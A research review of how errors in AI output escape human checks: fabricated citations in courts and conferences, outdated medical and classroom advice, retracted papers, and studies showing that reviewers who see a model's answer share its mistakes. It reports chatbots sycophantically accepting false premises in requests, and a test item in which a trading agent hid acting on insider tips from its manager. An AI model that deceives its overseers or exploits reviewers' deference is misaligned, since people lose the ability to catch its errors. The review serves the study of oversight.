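The database had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a case, but *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. In November 2026, *The Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search (quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026).

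Courts are a good place to catch fabrications because the other side gains by finding them. Peer reviewers have much less reason to look. Three to five reviewers read each paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and fabricated references, still found fabrications when it scanned 4,841 of those papers, and it published a list of 100 it had confirmed. Ansari counts 53 papers on that list, about 1% of those accepted. The true number is probably higher, because GPTZero says it found hundreds of fabricated references and published only some of them.

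In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from 2024 and 2025 at three other conferences, all on language processing. When the organisers of one of these, ACL, checked the final versions of papers accepted for 2026, they found fabricated references in over 100. But ACL's reviewers had already caught them in many other submissions, which the organisers had rejected. Reviewers can evidently catch fabricated references when a conference makes clear that they matter.

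Journals don't reliably remove fabricated references either. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with references they could not match to any known work. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the references they judged to be fabricated.

### Not looking and not noticing

Two of the NeurIPS references contained leftover template text. One listed "Firstname Lastname" as its author and included a note that the web address would follow. Anyone could see that this is wrong without knowing about AI, so the authors and reviewers had probably not read the entry.

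Ansari suggests that reviewers who do glance at a reference rely on shortcuts. They may check whether the title suits the subject, whether they recognise the authors, or whether the link works. About a third of the 100 references included an identifier that led to a real but unrelated paper, so a reviewer who only clicked the link would have found a paper and might have checked no further. The explanation is plausible, but Ansari inferred it from the references and did not ask any reviewers. Ansari's method also assigned two categories of failure to each reference, so the finding that every reference combined several kinds of failure is less striking than it sounds.

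Reviewers have an understandable reason not to check references, because fabricated ones are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 about 0.27% of references in the journal articles they studied were fabricated. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 370 references to find one, which would take around six hours at a minute each. Most reviewers would find nothing in a typical paper and learn that checking is a waste of time. Software can check references cheaply, and Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another AI conference, has hired GPTZero to check its submissions.

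Even looking up a citation can mislead a reviewer who stops at the search results. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, has a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite them. A reviewer who sees such an entry may conclude that the paper is real, so the safest check is to open the paper.

Looking something up only helps if the reader realises it needs checking. In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a medical AI model, that included a head scan report mentioning the "basilar ganglia", which do not exist. The basal ganglia help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. Tangermann writes in *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* that nobody caught the error for over a year.

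Neurologist Bryan Moore spotted the error and told Google, according to InsideHook's *Google’s Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain*. Google corrected its blog post and later said in a note that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. If so, Med-Gemini copied a human error, and readers may have missed it because they saw the word they expected, as people do with ordinary typing errors. Medical readers are especially likely to supply the right word without noticing.

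Google said the report's meaning was unchanged. A reader who mentally corrected the word would have understood it, but one who took it to mean the artery could have been misled, because doctors typically treat problems in the two places very differently.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Hicks distinguishes fabricated cases, which a free search tool can catch, from real cases that don't support the point, which take careful reading to catch. A case that a later court has overturned needs a third kind of check, because it can be real and accurately described but out of date. Hicks also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch these concessions.

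In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, the plaintiffs' lawyer knew there was a problem with a brief and still didn't fix it. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the defendants told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The lawyer admitted revising it with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

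There is little data on how common such errors are. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports an audit of 1,826 citations that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave for factual claims about technology companies. For 34.7% of them, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited. That percentage doesn't show how many of the pages were real but irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues believe that misused real sources are more common than non-existent ones and harder to detect, but they didn't measure them.

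None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch misused sources or invented details. Researchers can measure this directly by planting errors in documents, while the court and conference cases can only suggest why the rate might be low. To catch a misused source, a reviewer has to open it, find the relevant passage and understand it, which may take an hour for a long judgment. Reviewers may be least likely to do this for claims they believe, since some research on belief bias suggests that people mostly check claims they already doubt.

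People misused sources long before language models existed. Topaz and colleagues note that reference errors are common in peer-reviewed articles. A reviewer who finds one may therefore treat it as ordinary carelessness and not think to check the other references.

An invented detail in an otherwise accurate account can get past a reviewer who checks that the source exists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses to Topaz and colleagues, almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6. But it listed those papers' authors correctly only 28.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Opus. A wrong co-author does little harm to a reader who only wants to find the paper, but an invented quotation or dose could do much more, and the same check would miss it.

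### What the record leaves out

The published cases are all ones that somebody caught. Charlotin's database, for example, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fabrications that both sides and the judge missed.

Counts of fabrications also depend heavily on how researchers look for them. An audit in *The Lancet* flagged 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to The Decoder. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 in August 2025 alone, from the same archive of papers. The *Lancet* team identified individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues measured the rise in references they couldn't match since language models came into wide use. The second method can pick up many more fabrications but may also include some errors with other causes.

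The rise in fabricated references is clearer than their total number. The *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026, as reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The number of recorded court cases involving fabrications has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider fabrications a major problem given how few cases there are. Charlotin may well be right about citations to invented cases, which newer tools can look up.

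A falling count could also mean that the errors have become harder to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that courts catch 80% of non-existent cases and 10% of misdescribed real ones. If lawyers file 100 of each, the count is 90 errors. If better tools then halve the non-existent cases to 50 while misdescribed cases double to 200, the count falls to 60, although the total has risen from 200 to 250.

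## What happens when a model repeats outdated advice that practitioners still believe?

A checker who looks up the source will catch an invented paper but may miss outdated advice, because the old guideline or textbook is real and supports the claim. A qualified reviewer who learned the old advice in training may also confirm it from memory. The best-documented example is teachers, many of whom believe myths about the brain. Models often answer requests that assume such a myth without correcting it. In medicine, recent models give current advice more often than not, but their wrong recommendations tend to be outdated.

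### How old advice survives in a model

Suppose that 500 web pages a year recommended a treatment for 20 years, until a new guideline advised against it, and that 500 pages a year have given the new advice since then. Training text collected 18 months after the change would include 10,000 pages with the old advice and 750 with the new. Text collected before the change would include none with the new advice.

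In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence and are updated as new studies appear. Older reviews generally came up more often, probably because people had had longer to cite and discuss them. Models also did worse on questions from recent reviews, and the decline began years before their training text ended.

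Retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn after publication, also stay in circulation. Readers may find an archived copy from before the retraction or a Wikipedia page that still relies on the paper, as Thelwall (2026) points out in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*. Developers can collect the same pages as training text.

### How it survives in practitioners

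Many myths about the brain began as exaggerations of real findings. Some abilities, such as language, depend more on one side of the brain, but it doesn't follow that people are "left-brained" or "right-brained". Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, add that much of the original research is behind paywalls, so teachers rely on media reports, and that few people have training in both education and neuroscience. According to *Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare*, medical students still learn outdated theories about race.

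Expertise gives only partial protection against myths about the brain. When Macdonald and colleagues asked Americans about seven classic myths, the general public accepted 68% of them, educators 56%, and people who had taken many university courses on the brain 46%. Several studies have found that working teachers who know more true facts about the brain also accept more myths. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that teachers interested in the brain may come across more misinformation, or that believers in the myths may read more about it.

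Success at work doesn't seem to correct these beliefs either. *Are educational neuromyths actually harmful?* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a study in which 50 award-winning teachers were just as likely as trainees and other teachers to believe 13 of 15 myths. The researchers concluded that the myths may not harm teaching, though the award judges may have believed them too. Either way, a school can't assume that its best teachers would spot a myth in a model's lesson plan.

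### Myths about the brain in teachers' requests

Surveys typically find that teachers accept 40% to 60% of false statements about the brain. In one study, British and Dutch teachers accepted an average of 49%, but 93% of the British and 96% of the Dutch teachers believed that students learn better when lessons match their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory. Research has repeatedly found no such benefit.

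In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested three free chatbots on 20 of these myths. They first asked whether each statement was true, then wrote a request that took the myth for granted, such as asking for teaching resources for "my visual learners". They counted an error if the answer gave no hint that the assumption was wrong. In two further versions, they added an instruction to rely on scientific evidence or to correct unsupported assumptions. They gave each version to each chatbot 14 times.

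| Error rate | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the statement is true | 27.1% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Request that assumes the myth | 65.0% | 66.4% | 51.1% |
| Same request, asking for scientific evidence | 55.7% | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Same request, asking to correct unsupported assumptions | 24.3% | 21.1% | 13.7% |

The chatbots made about half as many errors as teachers when judging plain statements. But the chatbots' errors more than doubled when the statement was part of a request and they had to object to it. Models show the same weakness with false presuppositions in other subjects. Asking for scientific evidence hardly helped with DeepSeek, perhaps because a model can look for evidence on how to teach visual learners without checking whether they exist.

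When asked to correct unsupported assumptions, all three chatbots made more than 60% fewer errors. Moeller and Spitzer (2025), two of the researchers, recommend this instruction to teachers in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* But every request in the experiment contained a false assumption, so the results can't show whether the instruction also causes false alarms, as similar ones did on cancer questions. Teachers who feel sure of their assumptions also have little reason to add the instruction, so it may work better if a school builds it into the tool.

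A colleague who checks the lesson plan may not help much. If the colleague resembles the British teachers in the survey, there is a 93% chance that he or she also believes in learning styles. For an average myth, the chance would be about half.

### Race-based claims in medicine

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four chatbots on nine questions about race and medicine, asking each question five times. Several questions concerned kidney function, which doctors estimate from a blood test. Older formulas adjusted the result if the patient was Black, partly on the false assumption that Black people have more muscle. In 2021, the US National Kidney Foundation announced the removal of race from the calculation. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still recommended the adjustment in some answers, even when the question didn't mention race.

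All four chatbots also described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. But GPT-4 correctly answered every time that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold, and all four rejected the claim that white people have larger brains.

Medical trainees have held some of the same beliefs. In 2016, Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 222 white American medical students and residents. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40% of the first- and second-year students believed that Black people have thicker skin. About half of all the trainees accepted false beliefs of this kind. According to *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, those who did rated Black patients' pain lower than white patients' and recommended less suitable treatment for them. A doctor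 with these beliefs might therefore approve a model's advice to give a Black patient too little pain relief.

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave Hoffman and colleagues' questions to two models and compared the models' answers with the trainees'. On average, Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the 11 false statements, the trainees 12% and GPT-4 9%. The trainees' average is about 1.3 statements per person, which is compatible with half of them accepting false beliefs.

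The study doesn't report whether the models and trainees accepted the same statements. Deb and Rodman also told the models each trainee's age, sex and year of study, so the models may partly have been imitating a student. All of these models are now outdated, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### When a guideline changes

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts ("supported", "refuted" and "not enough information") would produce the outdated one 33% of the time, so the models may simply not have known the answers.

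Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 questions about changes between two versions of a medical guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know". GPT-5, working without a search tool, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the other two 2.9%. When it chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong recommendations would give 33%.

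A doctor who once learned that recommendation as correct might make the same error. But no doctors took the test, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen the outdated answer more or less often than GPT-5, or whether they would have chosen it on the same questions.

However, older advice doesn't always prevail over newer advice in a model's answers. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 correctly answered 79.7% of questions about current guidelines but only 37.7% of questions about earlier versions. Some of the current guidelines date back to 2008, so people have had many years to write about them. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff.

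Giving a model the updated guideline removes much, but not all, of the problem. For each of 1,709 guideline changes, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text of the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every part of the change in only 77.9%.

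Most of the incomplete answers did not repeat old advice. Of all the answers from the small Qwen3 4B, 41.5% were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept outdated content. Other incomplete answers left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Outdated content was more common when the guideline had changed the strength of an existing recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). An instruction to put the updated evidence first reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% overall, but did not clearly increase the number of complete answers.

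A partly updated answer may be harder to catch than one that ignores the change. It looks current because it mentions the new guideline, so a doctor who remembers the old version may not notice that the answer still includes one of the old conditions. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about cancer treatment, where a model may support outdated advice with evidence that met the standards of its time. For example, the European Association of Urology stopped recommending the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer in 2025, after its US approval for that use was withdrawn. A model could still cite the studies that led doctors to use it. The concern is plausible, but neither paper tested whether reviewers miss such errors.

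### Retracted papers

Thelwall asked three models without internet access about 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted well before the models' training text ended. In 82% of cases, GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. The rate was 84% for Gemma 3 and 88% for DeepSeek R1. All three were wrong on 125 of the papers, more than the 98 or so expected if their errors had been independent, so asking another offline model would be a poor way to check an answer.

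The models' answers often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract. The models may have searched the supplied text instead of drawing on their training, and a different question might have produced better answers. In an earlier test by Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, 2025), ChatGPT 4o-mini assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

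Newer tools do better, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The questions ranged from a request for an overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the papers. Three tools built for research didn't do this for any paper, possibly because some of them use databases that miss recent retractions. Depending on the tool, 2 to 8 of the 15 papers appeared in topic overviews without a warning. Under the study's strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

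A model can also identify the right paper without mentioning that it was retracted. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, described the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. Of ChatGPT-4o's 93 answers, 74 used a retracted paper, but only about half of the 93 mentioned a retraction. A reviewer could find the retraction by looking up the paper, but one who has relied on its findings for years may see no need to check.

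### Who decides that the model is wrong?

All of these error rates depend on an answer key that experts may dispute. Richter and colleagues classified the claim that fatty acid supplements improve academic achievement as a myth. Macdonald and colleagues had dropped the same statement from their survey in 2017 because the evidence on such supplements for ADHD was mixed. With 20 statements, each one contributes about 5 percentage points, so one or two debatable items could account for much of the chatbots' 26% to 27% error rate.

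Medical verdicts can be just as hard to score. In 2011, Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, it had concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against antibiotic resistance. Vladika and colleagues label the new verdict "supported", so a model that still answers "not enough information" counts as outdated, even though a cautious doctor might give the same answer after reading the 2019 review.

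Guidelines from different organisations also change at different times. The US approval of sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer ended before the European guideline changed. In that interval, a model that recommended the drug would have agreed with the European guideline, and one that advised against it would have agreed with the US change, so a checker could not have marked either answer wrong without choosing between the two authorities.

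Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing versions of a guideline from the same organisation and asking what the version from a particular year recommends. Each question then has a clear answer, but the score measures how well a model recalls a document, which isn't quite the same as how well it would advise a patient.

Grading is difficult even for experts. Two clinicians independently judged 300 of the answers in Zeng and colleagues' study and disagreed about whether the advice was clinically correct in 14% of them, then settled their differences by discussion. Of the 144 answers they judged incomplete, they considered 61 clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable. Counting every incomplete answer as an error would therefore more than double the number of apparently harmful mistakes in this group.

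### When the reviewer is out of date

A current model with a search tool may have information about a change before its reviewer does, and the reviewer may then "correct" good advice back to the old version. The figures for teachers illustrate how much damage this could do. Suppose a chatbot judges 100 statements about the brain and gets 26 wrong, and a teacher who would get 49 wrong replaces every answer with their own. If their mistakes are independent, the teacher corrects about 13 errors and introduces about 36. More overlap between their mistakes would reduce both numbers equally, so the net increase would still be 23 errors.

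Real teachers wouldn't overrule a chatbot every time, and some would change their minds after reading its explanation. The comparison also applies only to plain statements. When a teacher's own request contains the myth, the chatbot usually answers as if it were true, so the teacher has no correct answer to overrule.

Search doesn't guarantee that the model is up to date, either. With one search system, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but with another it fell to 76.6%. In one case, the system found the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which Guan and colleagues attribute to conflict with other documents it retrieved. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a model may also find the right guideline but apply it incompletely.

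None of these studies measured how often practitioners reject a correct, up-to-date answer that contradicts their training. Without that figure, a hospital can't tell whether its reviewers remove more outdated advice than they reintroduce. When a doctor and a model disagree, the latest guideline will often show which is out of date, but the doctor has no particular reason to check it when the model repeats the same outdated advice the doctor learned.

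## Does seeing the model's answer make the reviewer's mistakes more like the model's?

Seeing the model's answer usually makes reviewers' mistakes more like the model's, at least when the reviewers aren't experts in the subject. In the largest study, committees of three people corrected more than a third of a model's errors without help, but only about a fifth with a model's help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The effect depends on what people see. In another experiment, showing people sources without a verdict made them more accurate without making them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

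### People and models judging separately

In July and August 2026, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Most of the tasks resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. At least three people judged each item in each condition. The researchers treated them as a committee and took their most common answer as the committee's answer. They compared the committees with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

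Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% in all, so both were wrong on 34.7 − 12.7 = 22.0%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0%. The committees were wrong on 63% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with the 37.5% expected under independence.

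Errors were correlated between people and models (phi = 0.41), and more strongly between Sonnet and Gemini (phi = 0.60). In seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though people were slightly less accurate overall, so a less accurate judge can give a more useful second opinion.

### What changed when people had help

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In *Top-N assistance*, Sonnet proposed up to three answers, each with a short reason. People saw them in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. In *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could change Gemini's answers, and they answered the remaining questions and gave the final answer.

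The table shows what happened per 100 items, calculated from the study's rates.

| | Sonnet and unaided people | Sonnet and people shown its answers | Gemini and unaided people | Gemini and people given its subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.5 |
| Only the model right | 15.5 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| Only the committee right | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
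| Phi | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

With Sonnet's answers, the committees' accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's subtasks, their accuracy on items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy on items the models got right rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points respectively, so overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's answers and to 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. Individual raters showed the same pattern.

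By these figures, people who had seen Sonnet's answers made errors about as similar to Sonnet's as Gemini's were. (The phi of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues report comes from a subset of the items, so it differs slightly from the table's 0.39 for Sonnet.)

Seeing Sonnet's answer does little harm if the committee's answer is final. Per 100 items, the committee corrects 5.6 fewer of Sonnet's errors, but it also wrongly changes 4.8 fewer of Sonnet's right answers. The lost corrections matter more when the review is meant to catch the model's errors. On detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot, for example, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% when they saw Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% when they saw Gemini's subtasks. Their accuracy on the safe plans rose.

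People were drawn to Sonnet's first choice even though they didn't know which answer it was, so they can't simply have been deferring to it. On one set of deception questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right answer. Sonnet may have given better-sounding reasons for its first choice, or people may have found the same answer plausible for their own reasons.

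In one item, a trading program bought shares after insider tips. In a message to its manager, it mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. The answer key counts the message as not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's argument for the opposite answer was that the message was an attempt to hide the real reason for the trade. All three people who read this argument called the message deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

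With Gemini's subtasks, people often had little left to work out. Gemini had filled in the answers to 96% of the subtasks on cultural knowledge, and in 86.5% of those sessions it left none blank.

A model's help can also lead people to make mistakes that the model doesn't make. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues, and Gemini's own answer was correct. But Gemini gave three people different starting facts, and each of them arrived at a different wrong director.

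### How far to trust these figures

Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so the 22% can't be used to estimate how often people and models are both wrong in ordinary use. The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and weren't experts in the subjects they judged. Specialists would probably correct more of the models' errors when working alone, and they might stick to their own judgement more.

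The comparison between conditions is observational, because the team ran a separate study for each condition and can't show that it assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the household-robot items without help, so one or two unusually careful people could explain part of the drop there. But careless raters in the assisted groups can't explain the overall pattern, because they would also have done worse on the items the models got right, and the assisted groups did better on those.

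Each kind of help used only one model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. The models helped people without searching the web, but used search to produce the comparison answers on two of the datasets. The advice people saw therefore sometimes differed from the model answer that the researchers compared with people's own answers.

Some answers in the key are also doubtful. In one case, the key marked people wrong for following a model's verdict of "suspicious", although the transcript contained the behaviour the model described. When the key is wrong, a model that convinces people of the truth appears to be spreading an error.

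### Where people and models fail apart

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less room for people to correct the model. It compared GPT-5-mini with 420 people, also recruited through Prolific. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the items, and the majority of people were right on 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. These figures imply that both were wrong on about 22% of the items, compared with about 16% if their errors were independent.

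In three of the datasets, people and the model were good at different things. On factual questions, all 12 items that only people got right needed a single search, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when the answer depended on a chain of facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. On questions about suspicious assistants, people detected social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the model detected technical threats and departures from instructions in routine work.

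These differences suggest sending each question to either the human or the AI, depending on which is likely to answer it better. Shi and colleagues tried this by giving a model a set of rules based on Xu and colleagues' findings, but this approach did no better than always using the AI's answer. The differences may be specific to the datasets in which Xu and colleagues found them.

Xu and colleagues also showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, on 122 items for which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the items the model got right. On the items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

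In this study, the model's help did not make people less accurate on items the model got wrong, although it seems to have done so in the larger study. People without help got few of these items right, so accuracy had little room to fall, and the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct. But when the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions.

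### A convincing explanation or the evidence

People may make more mistakes when a model explains a wrong answer than when they get no help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims about topics in Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to fool players of a game. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete and was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly, by what they saw and whether GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right answer.

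| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read the explanation were right on 74% of the claims, and people who read the passages were right on 73%. But those who read the explanation shared more of their mistakes with GPT-3.5. Out of 100 claims, they would make about 24 mistakes, 14 of them on claims that GPT-3.5 also got wrong. Readers of the passages would make about 27 mistakes and share 10 with GPT-3.5. People took about a minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

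Showing people arguments for both sides helped them avoid GPT-3.5's errors but made its correct answers less useful. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly help either. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. A newer model that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer such clues.

Si and colleagues tested only 16 people in each condition. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The fact-checker searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the average person working alone was right on 75.1%.

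They then had ten groups of people judge some of the sentences, and nine of the groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. On the sentences it judged correctly, people who saw only its search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On the sentences it misjudged, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% without help, so the search results and quotations did no measurable harm.

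Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, people were significantly less accurate than those without help. Arguments for both sides neither raised nor lowered accuracy, perhaps because people ignored them. Only search results and quotations made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

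People who see the AI's quotations but not its verdict have to interpret them for themselves, so they may find the right answer in a passage the AI misread. But the AI still chooses what they read. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people did much worse when the passages lacked some of the evidence they needed. An AI and its reviewer could therefore make the same mistake because both lacked the same evidence.

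Jain and colleagues got their best result by keeping the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and, for the other 280 sentences, using the majority answer of people who were shown quotations. This was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made the raters less accurate than giving them no help. These later results are a concern for workplaces, where people review AI output every day.

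### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a reviewer who doesn't defer to a model can misuse its answer by treating evidence they have both seen as new. In an invented example, 1 in 5 patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. This raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

An AI then examines the same X-ray and reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. A doctor who treats this as equally strong new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. But the AI's report adds no new evidence, so the chance of pneumonia is still 50%. If the AI had relied on a blood test that the doctor hadn't seen, 80% could have been right.

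Correlation neglect here means counting information twice when the person and the AI share it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses a mathematical model to work out when this makes an AI's advice harmful. In the model, the person and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of information, and *information overlap* is the share of the AI's information that is redundant for the person. An ideal reasoner can't do worse on average with more information, but a person who counts the shared part twice can do worse.

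When overlap is low, the person always benefits from the advice. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a better one adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting. When overlap is high, advice is never the best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. In all three cases, a good enough AI does better alone than the person does with its advice. The result assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, so it shows possible outcomes but not how often they occur.

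An experiment with more than 225 radiologists found signs of the same problem, according to *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, Alex Moehring, for an MIT research initiative. The AI estimated probabilities from chest X-rays and was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

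The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring says they acted as if the AI's reading were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, so they counted the shared evidence twice. The drop in accuracy fits the mathematical model, because an uncertain reading adds little new information to make up for this double counting.

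The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions less weight than their accuracy justified. In another experiment that Moehring describes, fact-checkers sometimes overruled AI predictions made with 95% confidence, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Seeing a model's answer doesn't always make people agree with it. Both experiments used an AI that gives a probability, and people may respond differently to a language model's written argument.

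In Shi and colleagues' results, agreement from a committee that had seen Sonnet's answers was very little evidence that Sonnet was right. If a committee's mistakes were independent of Sonnet's, both would be wrong on about 24% of the items that they either both got right or both got wrong. The actual share was 31% for unaided committees and 34% for committees that had seen Sonnet's answers, which is close to Sonnet's 35% error rate on all items. The error rate may have been somewhat lower where the committee and Sonnet gave the same answer, rather than different wrong answers.

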